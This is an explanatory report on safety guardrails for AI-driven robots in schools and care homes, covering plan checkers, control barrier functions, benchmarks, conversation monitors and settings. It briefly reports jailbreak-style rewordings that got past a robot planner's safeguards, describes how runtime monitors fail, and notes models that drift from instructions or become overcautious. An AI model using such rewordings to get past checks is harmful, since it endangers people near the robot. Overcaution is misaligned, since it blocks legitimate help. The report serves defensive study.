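Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a guardrail called RoboGuard. Its designer first writes general rules in plain language. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model separate from the planner then combines these rules with a map of the places, objects and people around the robot to produce specific rules for that setting. This model never receives the user's request, so a user cannot word a request in a way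 that makes it drop a rule.

The specific rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen during a sequence of actions. A rule for the can might be "never release an object close to an edge". A conventional program then checks the plan step by step. The robot carries out the plan if it satisfies every rule; otherwise, the program substitutes one that does.

The researchers prove that this last stage always produces a plan that complies with the specific rules. The proof does not cover the language model that wrote the rules, and RoboGuard's failures in tests came from that model. Some scenarios, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

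In simulation, the researchers tested ten phrasings of each of seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. They tried each phrasing in three settings, for 210 trials per condition. The planner refused nearly all direct requests, and RoboGuard reduced unsafe plans from 1.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers manipulated the wording to get past the planner's own safeguards, RoboGuard reduced unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. It blocked none of the safe tasks.

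On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful instructions and allowed all ten safe ones, but these are small samples. Even if the trials were independent, a guardrail that missed 8% of harmful instructions would have about a one in twenty chance of stopping all 35, and one that wrongly blocked a quarter of safe tasks would have a similar chance of allowing all ten. The 35 instructions were also rewordings of the same seven behaviours, most of them deliberate abuse, whereas a classroom robot is more likely to cause harm by mistake, such as by putting something heavy on a wobbly shelf.

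Schools and care homes usually cannot alter the AI model in a robot they buy. *RoboSafe* (2025) adds safety checks without changing the model. The checks run as program code before each action, and if one fails, the system blocks the action or requests a new plan. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into runtime monitors, and a school might one day do the same with its own handbook. But handwritten rules work poorly in cluttered rooms, according to *HomeGuard* (2026), because the objects can interact in too many ways to list. *HomeGuard* instead uses an AI model that interprets images as the guardrail. This covers more situations, but the check then depends on another model that can be wrong.

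### Correcting movement with a control barrier function

A good plan can still lead to an unsafe movement if somebody steps in the way, so the last check is a filter between the controller and the motors. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the general approach, in which the filter intercepts each proposed action and changes it only as much as needed to keep the robot safe.

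A control barrier function is one way to calculate the change. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's position x that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The safe set is every position where h(x) ≥ 0. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

**dh/dt ≥ −αh**

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from the boundary, h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed of approach also shrinks. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall further, so the robot cannot cross.

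In the corridor example, a child stands still x metres ahead of the robot, which must stay at least 0.5 m away. The calculation has three steps:

1. The safety function is the distance to spare, h = x − 0.5.
2. The robot approaches at speed v, so the distance shrinks at that rate and dh/dt = −v.
3. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α(x − 0.5), which rearranges to **v ≤ α(x − 0.5)**.

The filter compares this limit with the 0.5 m/s that the controller asks for and sends the lower of the two to the wheels.

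| Distance to child | Speed with α = 0.25 | Speed with α = 1 | Speed with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.13 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.06 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardest braking needed | 0.13 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |

A low α makes the robot slow down early, so it may creep along a busy corridor. A high α delays braking, so the brakes limit how high α can be. The corridor robot stops from 0.5 m/s in half a second, a deceleration of 1 m/s², so α can be at most 2. On the wet floor that doubled its braking time, α can be at most 1. Engineers should also add at least 0.1 m to the half-metre gap to cover the robot's reaction time.

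The guarantee weakens if the child moves. If the child approaches at speed u, the limit becomes v ≤ α(x − 0.5) − u. For a child running at 3 m/s, with α = 1, the robot must be stationary when the child is 3.5 m away. At 2 m the limit is −1.5 m/s, which means reversing at three times the robot's normal speed. The robot cannot reverse that fast, so the filter can no longer keep the half-metre gap.

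### The 10 cm rule in a kindergarten

The filter enforces a boundary, but somebody has to decide where the boundary belongs. In March 2026, Odinokov and Yavorskiy proposed a method in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*. Their example is a humanoid that carries objects in a kindergarten, and its task is to place a can on a table. The method has five steps:

1. List everything that needs protection. The list includes the children, teachers and other staff, the robot, the furniture and the kindergarten's reputation. Nobody ranks or removes items at this stage, to avoid blind spots.
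2. List the ways in which each could come to harm. The can might fall on a child, its contents might spill, or a child might reach out suddenly and collide with the robot.
3. Turn these exposures into specific chains of events. The robot puts the can 2 cm from the edge, a child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls.
4. Build a simulated classroom and generate many versions of the scene, with different tables, can weights and lighting. Label each placement as safe or too close to the edge.
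5. Train the robot's models on these images to detect table edges, and to override the plan if the can would end up too close.

The resulting rule is that the robot must place any object at least 10 cm from the table edge. The analysis explains the rule's purpose but does not derive the distance, which the paper introduces at the start as an existing local policy. The paper reports no experiments in simulation or on a real robot.

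Based on a rough calculation, 10 cm seems reasonable but not generous. If a bump suddenly moves the table at speed v, the can slides about v²/(2μg) across the top, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration. With μ = 0.3, a plausible value for a dry tabletop, the can slides 10 cm if the table moves at 0.77 m/s. On a wet tabletop with μ = 0.1, 0.44 m/s is enough. A running child might move a light table that fast, though probably not a heavy one.

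The rule also covers only one of the exposures in the second step. A small child can easily reach 10 cm across a table and pull over a hot drink. A school could still make good use of the first three steps, which resemble an ordinary risk assessment and need only paper and people who know the room. A teacher may notice a hazard like the hot drink before an engineer does.

### How well AI models recognise physical danger

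Some plan checkers rely on a foundation model to recognise hazards that nobody has written down. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this ability. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that the wording of the robot's written rules affected results on the first version. One model's answers to questions about injuries matched the reference answers 87.6% of the time when its rules were Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and 94.7% of the time with the best alternative.

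Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They used AI to turn American emergency departments' accounts of real injuries into short written scenarios and videos. They also generated images to test whether models follow a robot's physical limits.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | Three leading models wrong 7.7% of the time on average |
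| Judge the effect of a proposed action | The same 319 scenarios | Top models wrong about 26% of the time |
| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong by up to 0.75 seconds on average |
| Point only to objects within the robot's stated limits | 164 images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising a danger described in writing than at choosing a safe action. In one image test, the model was given a 20 kg lifting limit for its robot and had to point to the objects the robot could handle. Extra training on only 200 examples gave one model the lowest violation rate of all. These were the leading models of September 2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. Smaller models, which can run quickly on the robot itself, generally did worse.

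Eide and Holt cite the violation rate as evidence that leading models would mishandle the insulin request. This goes beyond the result, because the images tested limits such as weight, temperature and gripper shape, not whether a robot has authority to give medicine.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to what a school or care home needs. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, withholds tasks the robot is unlikely to manage, triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close, and asks for human help when an instruction is unclear. Hansen and Xu report that Google's July 2026 reasoning model follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor. The model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear.

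Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses of the model, including in healthcare and wherever a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. An earlier Google DeepMind page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes the automatic stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A care home should ask which model its robot uses and whether the model's terms permit use in a care home.

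*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several other benchmarks that test robots in simulated homes. In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 450 hazardous tasks, models refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. *CAPSafe* (2026) suggests that general warnings are an unreliable remedy. Abstract safety guidelines helped only the proprietary models, while examples of safe plans consistently helped models complete tasks safely. Adding "be careful around children" to a school robot's instructions may therefore change its behavior very little.

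None of these experiments put a child or a frail adult near a real robot. Children appear in the ASIMOV-2.0 scenarios, including a three-year-old who has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) takes some of the hazards for its 91 dangerous scenes from an international guide to child safety in product standards. But objects in its simulator have no temperature or contents, so a mug of scalding tea is the same as an empty one. The experiments cover risks to frail adults no better than risks to children.

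### Perception, rules and time

One recent experiment separates the reasons such checks fail. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that writes its own rules as the robot moves. From the camera image, an AI model might produce a rule to keep away from a wet-floor sign. Other software marks the area on a map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of it.

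CORE succeeded in 95% of 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street. Half of the trials drew the robot toward an unsafe area, and a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the violations in those trials. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in about 87% of 30 trials. The control barrier function caused none of the failures in either set. In simulation, the AI model sometimes failed to produce the right rule in time, or the software put a hazard in the wrong place. On the real robot, most failures happened because the software put a hazard in the wrong place or failed to detect it.

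The filter therefore depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. If the robot's detector misses a child, as detectors often do in street images, h stays positive and the robot continues at full speed. Plan checkers have the same weakness, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. The map must also be precise enough for the rule being enforced. CORE's map has cells 20 cm wide, which is adequate for steering around a sign but too coarse to enforce a 10 cm rule on a table.

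Rules can also miss harm that comes later. In about a third of the unsafe tasks in *CAPSafe*, a hazard remained after the robot had finished. For example, a can near the edge of a table may fall when the robot is back at its charger, so a filter that checks only the robot's own movement would not detect the hazard.

A correct rule can still arrive too late. CORE's filter updates its commands ten times a second, but the AI model that writes the rules took 4.1 seconds per image on average. In that time the corridor robot travels about 2 m, and a child running at 3 m/s covers about 12 m. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but identified unsafe areas correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger one. CORE's guarantee assumes that the robot detects an unsafe area before entering it. This is reasonable for a wet-floor sign, but when a child runs out of a classroom, the robot has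 to rely on the faster physical limits.

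## Software limits on what the robot may say

A robot that speaks through a foundation model composes each reply as it talks, so nobody can review what it will say before it meets a child. Speech is also harder to check than movement. Whether a can is 10 cm from the edge of a table can be measured, but a sentence that comforts one resident may upset another.

Developers can train the model to behave well, give it written instructions, filter its incoming and outgoing messages, restrict it to approved material, or run a monitor that follows the whole conversation. The model's developer completes the training before the robot exists, so a school or care home has no say in it, but it may have some influence over the other controls.

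### Training and written instructions

In the most common kind of safety training, people compare possible replies and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own replies against a written list of principles, and the developer trains it on the revised replies.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* reports large gains from these training methods but notes that they give only statistical assurance. Training makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible. The training examples cover a tiny part of what a class of six-year-olds might say, and the people who rated the replies had their own ideas of what is acceptable. Training can also make a model too cautious. For example, a robot might change the subject whenever a pupil mentions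 blood, which would hinder a biology lesson and, more seriously, stop it from helping a child with a nosebleed.

Written instructions, usually called the prompt, reach the model before the conversation starts. They might tell it to use short sentences, speak to children aged five to seven and avoid medical advice. This is the cheapest control, and some suppliers may let a school write part of the prompt. But there is no guarantee that the model will follow the instructions. Small changes in wording can change its behaviour, and it can drift from the instructions as a conversation goes on. For example, a tutor may start at the right level but become too advanced or repetitive after several turns.

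The paper, by researchers from Yale and Kyoto, reports this drift in their own experiments. When they told leading language models to make small talk, the models reliably went back to offering information and help. In the paper's imagined example, a care home resident asks a robot how it would spend a sunny weekend and gets a temperature forecast. That reply is only tiresome, but in a chat about a sore stomach the same habit could lead to medical advice.

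### Filters and approved material

A filter is a separate program that sorts messages into categories such as self-harm, hate speech or sexual content, and blocks or flags those that score too high. It can check the child's words before they reach the model, the robot's reply before the child hears it, or both. Examples include OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard. Filters are easy to update and work with any model, but they cover only the categories on their list. They can miss subtle harm and may work less well in some languages, which matters in a class where the pupils speak several.

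The supplier also has to choose how strict the filter should be. Suppose a classroom robot gives 1,000 replies a day and one of them would be harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones will let a harmful reply through about once every ten school days and block about 20 harmless replies a day. A stricter setting that catches 99% but wrongly blocks 10% will let a harmful reply through only about once every 100 school days, but it will block about 100 harmless replies a day. With that many harmless replies blocked, a teacher might well ask for the looser setting within a week.

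Many filters judge one message at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up gradually. A robot could tell a child every day that it loves their chats, and the filter would pass each remark. A short demonstration can miss gradual harm too, because separate questions don't show whether the robot's replies drift over a long conversation. Even if a supplier's robot answers 30 questions without a bad reply, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in ten. A better commissioning test would include at least one long conversation, preferably with an adult who keeps changing the subject, as children do.

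Limiting the robot to approved material gives a site much tighter control. In the strictest version, the robot can use only sentences that somebody has written and checked. In a looser version, the model composes its own sentences but bases them on approved documents, and another program checks whether the documents support each reply. With software such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, developers can instead define the permitted topics and the course a conversation may follow.

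A fully scripted robot can say only what someone has approved, which no other control on this list can guarantee. But it has no suitable reply when a child in the middle of a spelling exercise says that her dog has died. The looser version handles unexpected remarks better, but the software may find the wrong document, and a reply can match a document that is wrong or out of date.

### The Grounded Observer

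The Grounded Observer, the framework that the Yale and Kyoto researchers propose, is a runtime monitor for whole conversations. It separates the model that talks from the software that checks the talk:

1. A base model proposes a reply. The framework assumes that this model may break any of the rules.
2. The observer measures the reply and the conversation so far. Some measurements are simple, such as a word count. Others are estimates, such as how frustrated the person seems, and some cover many turns, such as whether the robot keeps ignoring signs of distress.
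3. The observer compares these measurements with a set of rules, which the researchers call overlays. Each rule produces a short explanation of any problem and a score for how serious it is.
4. The system passes the reply, sends it back to the base model with instructions for rewriting it, or redirects the conversation with a prepared reply.

A developer can adjust how strictly each rule applies. In the paper's example, the robot must show empathy when a person is frustrated. Software scores the empathy in a proposed reply from 0 to 1, and the rule calls for at least 0.50. A reply still passes if its score falls short of 0.50 by no more than a tolerance the developer sets.

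| Empathy score | Shortfall | Loose rule (tolerance 0.05) | Strict rule (tolerance 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Passes, perhaps with advice for the next reply | Goes back for rewriting |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Goes back for rewriting | Goes back for rewriting |

A school would want strict rules on subjects such as self-harm and looser ones on style. The rules are separate from the base model, so a developer can change them without retraining it, and the same robot could follow different rules with five-year-olds and eleven-year-olds. Some rules forbid certain replies, some steer the robot from one kind of reply towards another, and others encourage a particular kind when the conditions are right.

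The underlying mathematics is short. If π(a | s) is the probability that the base model gives reply a at point s in the conversation, the observer changes it to

**πᴼ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × 1{a is admissible at s}**

The last factor is 1 if the reply is within the tolerance of every rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model has three possible replies with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first breaks a rule. The observer removes it, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If all three break a rule, the robot needs a prepared reply. It may also need one if two rules conflict or if the measurements are too uncertain to trust.

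This is the same idea as the filter that keeps the corridor robot half a metre from a child, but the measurements are much less reliable. A sensor can measure distance, but an empathy score of 0.47 is software's estimate of something people disagree about, and the difference between 0.47 and 0.50 may mean nothing. If the software fails to detect that a child is upset, the rule about upset children never takes effect, and nobody gets a warning.

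The researchers acknowledge in their paper that the framework "does not provide absolute formal guarantees". *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy*, an earlier research statement by Ramnauth (2025), made the stronger claim that the framework had "enabled behavioral guarantees" in several studies. If a supplier uses the word "guarantee", a school should ask exactly what the software measures and how often the measurement is wrong.

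The paper also proposes three extensions. The first looks ahead. If someone tells a support robot that nobody would care if they disappeared, a reply suggesting a good night's rest is polite and might pass every rule on tone, but it does not address the danger. A second model could simulate the next few turns, find that the conversation often gets worse, and reject the reply in favour of one that brings in help. The second extension tightens a rule as the conversation nears a limit, so a tutor that has just made several blunt corrections is allowed to make only gentle ones. The third uses several observers and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

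### A week of small talk at home

The fullest published figures on the observer in use come from *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (autism spectrum disorder), by Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025). They placed Jibo, a tabletop robot 28 cm tall, in 25 homes for about a week each. The participants were autistic adults aged 18 to 68. Ten lived with caregivers, and four of these also had an intellectual disability. Jibo gave them practice in greeting someone, taking turns and changing the subject. It ran without an operator during a daily period of up to three hours that each participant chose, and no researcher entered the homes.

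The observer checked the robot's replies for length, tone, excessive detail and coherence. Over 225 sessions the robot gave 9,870 replies, and the observer rejected almost two thirds of the first versions.

| Version of the reply | Number rejected | Share of all replies | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,415 | 65% | Too long, too detailed |
| Second | 2,072 | 21% | Incoherent, too long |
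| Third | 98 | 1% | Too long |

The observer's advice clearly changed what the model wrote. If each new version had been another attempt with the same 65% chance of failing, about 27% of replies would have failed three times, but only 1% did. The advice also made some second versions too short to make sense. To keep the conversation moving, the system allowed at most three rewrites, so in those 98 cases the robot presumably spoke the fourth version whether or not it was better.

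These figures measure how well the robot met the observer's own standards for small talk. They don't show how it handled more serious topics. About 84% of participants' responses kept to ordinary topics, but others concerned bullying at work or the death of a relative.

A reply can also meet all the standards and still misinterpret what the person said. One man mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, and the robot started asking about cheeses. His mother told the researchers that he often got confused, and sometimes frustrated, when the robot misunderstood him. Eight other participants had similar difficulties. A question about cheese is short, friendly and apparently on topic, so a rule about length or tone would not block it.

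The robot also had to detect when to keep quiet. Ramnauth and colleagues surveyed 50 autistic adults before building the system. Twelve were wary of having the robot at home, and one worried that other people might overhear the practice. The researchers therefore had the robot check the room before each conversation. One program counted the people in view of the camera, and another classified any speech as coming from people in the room or from a source such as a television. If they detected at least two people and a live conversation, the robot skipped its turn and made up for it later. The researchers concluded that doing nothing was often the robot's most important safety behaviour.

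This check has gaps because both conditions have to be met. It would not stop the robot from starting a practice session in front of a visitor who was quietly watching television, or while a visitor was talking outside the camera's view. The check also requires the robot to watch and listen, which is awkward for someone who worries about being overheard.

The participants seemed to benefit. They started 34% of the conversations in their first session and 64% in their last, and the share of turns in which they made eye contact rose from 24% to 51%. But the study had no control group, and the participants may just have got used to the robot, so Ramnauth and colleagues avoid strong claims about its effect.

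### A robot in a school's calming room

RESET, short for Robot-Enhanced Social Emotional Therapy, used the observer in a harder setting. The robot ran autonomously for a month in a school's de-escalation room, a quiet space where an aide takes a child who is overwhelmed by anger, panic or anxiety. The school was an American public school for kindergarten to fifth grade, roughly ages 5 to 11, and Ramnauth's *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy* places it in New York City. Its pupils included children with autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

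The robot could greet a child and offer small talk, a breathing exercise, an activity about noticing the surroundings, or drawing and storytelling. It relied heavily on approved material, because the content of the activities came from templates. The observer's main job was therefore timing, which it handled at two levels:

- Each activity had its own observer and its own rules. During drawing, for example, the robot could encourage the child but not correct the picture.
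- A higher-level observer controlled whether the robot started an activity, stayed silent, stopped or switched to something else. It looked for signs such as long silences, repeated refusals and fixation on one topic. If a child was fixated, the robot could move from chatting to breathing. If a child kept refusing to answer, it stopped asking.

A calm child may enjoy being asked what they would like to talk about, but the same question can overwhelm a panicking child. Developers train language models to be thorough and responsive, but thorough, responsive replies can make things worse in this setting. A shorter reply or silence was often better. At other times the robot had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, even though this would be rude in most other settings.

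Checking a reply takes time, and the effect of the delay depends on the setting. In the small-talk experiments, people sometimes took the pause during a rewrite for thoughtfulness. A late reply can seem dismissive to a distressed child. Adding checks therefore does not always make a robot safer, and a supplier should be able to state how long its robot takes to answer with all of them switched on.

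The evidence from RESET is limited. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* leaves its results to a separate paper and gives no figures for how many pupils used the robot or how quickly they calmed down. It describes RESET, the home study and the small-talk experiments as demonstrations, "not as definitive validation of the observer architecture", and notes that they do not prove the observer works better than other methods. RESET does show that a school can host such a robot for a month. Finding out whether the observer prevents harm would require comparing the same robot with and without it, ideally in a study run by people who did not design the observer.

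These robots used models older than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the output of newer models probably needs fewer rewrites. The researchers argue that better models make a monitor more necessary, because a more capable model can do more things that need limits. This seems right for a robot that can open doors or send messages. It is less obvious for a robot that only chats, because a better model may follow instructions reliably enough that the monitor rarely has to correct it.

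### Words the robot mishears

The controls on a conversation depend on speech recognition software, which turns sound into text, because a filter can check only the words it receives. In the home study, irregular pauses, repeated words and unexpected intonation sometimes caused the software to misinterpret a participant or miss the speech entirely. Ramnauth and colleagues noticed these errors when they corrected the transcripts, and attribute them to software trained largely on the speech of neurotypical people in controlled conditions. None of the participants mentioned the errors in interviews.

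Young children are likely to cause similar trouble because their voices are high, their pronunciation is still developing, and they talk over each other. In a care home, a resident whose speech is slurred after a stroke might cause it too.

Speech recognition errors matter for safeguarding. Suppose a child tells the robot, "My uncle hurts me when Mum is out." As a rough estimate, if the software gets each word wrong independently with probability p, it gets all eight words right with probability (1 − p)⁸.

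| Assumed error rate per word | Chance that all eight words are correct | Chance of losing the word "hurts" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 5% |
| 10% | 43% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% | 20% |

The filter probably needs the word "hurts", though it doesn't need every word. If the software transcribes "hurts" as "hugs", the sentence becomes harmless and the robot may reply that the uncle sounds nice. At an error rate of 10%, the software would get this word wrong in about one disclosure in ten, before counting any other error. Real errors tend to cluster, so the error rate would probably be higher than average for a child who is crying or whispering.

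A single accuracy figure for speech recognition could hide poor results for children, as a single figure for pedestrian detection does. A school should ask for the error rate among children of its pupils' age in a noisy room. It can also run its own check by having pupils read a list of ordinary sentences to the robot and comparing the transcript with the list. When the software has low confidence in its transcript, the safest reply is usually a request for clarification, which the Grounded Observer can trigger.

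### When a child asks the robot to keep a secret

Children who helped design Haru, a prototype companion robot, wanted to tell it personal stories as long as it did not pass them on. Honda Research Institute Japan developed Haru and worked with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on its design for children. According to UNICEF's case study of the project, *Honda Research Institute Japan & European Commission, Joint Research Centre*, the designers responded with privacy controls that give children, their parents and caretakers the main say over private information.

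Those controls suit a story about a falling-out with a friend but not a disclosure of abuse, especially when the child is afraid of the parent who controls the information. School staff learn never to promise a child secrecy, and a robot needs the same rule, without exceptions. It should also explain the rule before the child starts talking, because a child who learns afterwards that the robot has told someone may not confide in anybody again.

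The robot Haru tells children in simple phrases which sensors and cameras it uses, and it offers to turn the camera off and carry on without tracking their movements. A school robot could explain in the same way that it will tell a particular teacher if someone might get hurt. An approved script suits this explanation because the wording matters and the situation is foreseeable. The script is only useful if the robot's message reaches a member of staff who acts on it.

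### Attachment and mistaken identity

Emotional dependence is hard to prevent with a filter because no single sentence causes it. One participant in the home study, who described daily life as isolating, liked that the robot asked about their day when "there's no one else to talk to". That is a benefit during a week of conversation practice, but after a year it might mean that the robot has replaced company the person still needs.

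Ramnauth and colleagues treated the rise in conversations that participants started themselves as a sign of progress, which is reasonable when the aim is to practise starting conversations. In a lonely care home resident, the same rise could be an early sign of dependence. Looking at the resident's life away from the robot, such as whether they still come to lunch, would help distinguish progress from dependence.

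Some evidence suggests that a robot can bring people together. Five parents in the home study found that it made difficult subjects easier to raise with their adult children. Another parent said that after practising with the robot, their daughter began to join in at the dinner table and ask other people about their day. These are parents' impressions after about a week, but they suggest that what the robot encourages people to do matters as much as how long they spend with it.

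Limits on time and role can provide some of the protection. RESET kept its activities short because it aimed to get children back to class rather than keep them talking. The home robot practised only during the hours its owner had chosen, and its rules were meant to stop it from taking on the role of a friend or an unqualified counsellor. The people running a site can ask for both kinds of limit without knowing anything about language models.

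What a robot says about itself also matters, because children can believe that it has feelings. UNICEF warns that this belief could leave them open to deception or manipulation. One response is to keep the robot from claiming to have a human life. *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning* (Wright, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in robots that teach children about emotions and relationships. UChicago News' *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend* reports that robots without invented feelings or backstories could effectively supplement lessons in Chicago schools. A robot tutor may therefore have little need to pretend, although a child can still get too attached to a robot that teaches well.

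Honesty rules are harder to apply to small talk. The robot in the home study talked about its favourite foods and hobbies, although it has none. A strict rule against invented preferences would have prevented much of the conversation the participants were there to practise. But they were adults who knew they were training with a machine. A four-year-old may not distinguish a machine from a person in the same way, so a nursery has good reason to choose the stricter rule, even if it makes the robot duller.

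Dementia makes the problem even harder. A resident may mistake the robot for a grandchild or a nurse, and may forget by the afternoon what was explained that morning. Repeating the explanation every time could distress them, but playing along would deceive someone who cannot recognize the deception. The home study and RESET offer little guidance because they involved autistic adults and schoolchildren.

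Ramnauth discusses a related case in which a robot knows where the car keys are and a person with dementia might try to drive, and regards keeping quiet about the keys as protection, not deception. That view is harder to accept when the resident asks the robot directly whether it knows where they are, because "no" would be a lie. Staff and family can agree on an answer in advance so that the model doesn't improvise one. For example, "Let's ask Maria about the keys" is honest and brings in someone who can judge whether the resident should be driving.

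## Changing the factory settings: features, zones, accounts and updates

The supplier provides most of the controls on what a robot says, but a site can usually change the robot's settings itself. The site first assesses its rooms and users, because every setting depends on them. It then configures the robot, tests it, records the settings, and tests again whenever the software changes.

### The rooms, the users and the manual

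The assessment starts with a walk along the robot's intended route at the busiest time of day. The assessor measures the narrowest gap and notes slopes, floors that get wet and places where the Wi-Fi drops out. The assessor also notes who uses the space, such as a pupil with a walking frame or one who panics at sudden noises. A care home should repeat the walk in the evening, when the lights are low and fewer staff are on duty.

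Suppose the walk for the corridor robot covers a corridor 30 m long and 2 m wide. Coat pegs and classroom doors line 12 m of it, and the infants' wing is at the far end.

The next step is to read the manual, because the manufacturer may already have ruled out the site's intended use. Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, warns that its robot dogs are unsuitable for people under 18. It also warns against using them around children, elderly people or disabled people, or in crowds where people are less than 1 m apart. But Unitree gives the age limit as 14 in the manual for the Go2, one of these dogs.

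*Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*, a safety sheet for Unitree's humanoids on a Slovenian reseller's site, rules out use near children, elderly people and anyone with reduced mobility. It recommends a distance of at least 1 m and requires the operator to keep the robot in sight. It also lists education among the robot's intended purposes. A university teaching adults could meet all these conditions, but no change of settings would let a primary school meet them. A school that slows the robot down and puts it in front of seven-year-olds is still acting against the instructions, which would probably count against the school if a child got hurt.

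Care providers who visit people in their own flats have a similar problem with Spot, because Boston Dynamics also excludes home use unless the documentation provides for it.

Two universities have turned such warnings into local rules. In London, UAL Creative Computing Institute's *Using Go1 Edu robot dog by Unitree* requires an induction, a minimum age of 18 and a distance of 1 m from people and obstacles. Users may take the dog only to places named in the institute's risk assessment, and must contact a particular member of staff before using it anywhere else. At the University of Melbourne, NExT Lab's *Operational Health & Safety* sets the distance at 2 m and advises users to try the robot on flat, clear ground first. Both sets of rules rely on adults who have read them. A six-year-old cannot judge 1 m reliably, so a school would need a barrier, or at least a line of tape on the floor and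 an adult beside it.

### Features to switch off

The site should list everything the robot can sense and do, then keep only what the job requires. The corridor robot needs to detect obstacles and follow a route, but it doesn't need a microphone or to store pictures.

Drobnjak, Terzic and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in the Age of Robotics*, suggest similar limits for classroom robots. Facial recognition and emotion estimation would be off by default. Teachers could reduce or stop the sensing during sensitive activities, and the robot would pause recording in private areas such as bathrooms. It would delete recordings automatically after a short time. The law has already settled some of these choices, since the EU bans emotion recognition in schools and New York State bans facial recognition in its schools. Drobnjak and colleagues illustrate their proposals with a hypothetical robot and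 do not test them. They also observe that people without technical training cannot easily distinguish harmless sensing from intrusive sensing. The camera that helps a robot avoid a chair may also identify the child sitting on it, so a school cannot always disable a feature by covering or removing its sensor, and must then trust the software switch.

Pepper, a child-sized humanoid on wheels, has a default mode that suits a shop better than a care home. According to *Understanding Autonomous Life settings*, part of Maxtronics' documentation for the robot, a new Pepper arrives with this mode, Autonomous Life, switched on. The robot turns its head towards people, looks for someone willing to talk, and listens and tries to reply when anyone comes close. In a care home lounge, it could try to talk to a resident who has come in for another reason.

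Maxtronics' *Switching Autonomous life on and off* explains that pressing the button on Pepper's chest twice turns the mode off, after which the robot sighs and goes to a resting posture. Two more presses turn it back on. An eight-year-old can do this too, so the setting is useful but too easy to reverse to count as a safety layer.

Other features have to stay on. RobotLAB, an education reseller, publishes instructions for switching off the fall manager on NAO, a small walking humanoid, when a project requires it. On Pepper, software needs the owner's consent to switch off the protection that keeps the moving base from hitting people. Maxtronics' *External-collision avoidance API* shows that software can switch off the equivalent protection for the arms without that consent, so a downloaded classroom activity could do this without the school's knowledge. The list of settings should include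 safety features that nobody may turn off, and staff should check those features after installing any new activity.

Adding hardware is a much bigger change than altering a setting. Boston Dynamics sells Spot's arm in the EU and the UK as "partly completed machinery", a legal category for equipment that somebody still has to build into a finished machine. A site that fits such a part should ask who is responsible for assessing the finished machine.

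### Weapons detection in Santa Fe

The best-documented case of a school leaving a robot's feature off comes from Santa Fe High School in New Mexico, which began testing a security robot in June 2023. The robot, about 1.8 m tall and 180 kg, patrolled the grounds day and night with cameras covering all directions. The school disabled weapons detection for the pilot, according to *Your School's Next Security Guard May Be an AI-Enabled Robot* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023). That December the school board voted to keep the robot for the rest of the school year at $5,900 a month, according to *A.I. security robot is here to stay* in the student newspaper, The Demon Tattler. Weapons detection was still off, and the district's head of security said he would consider activating it later.

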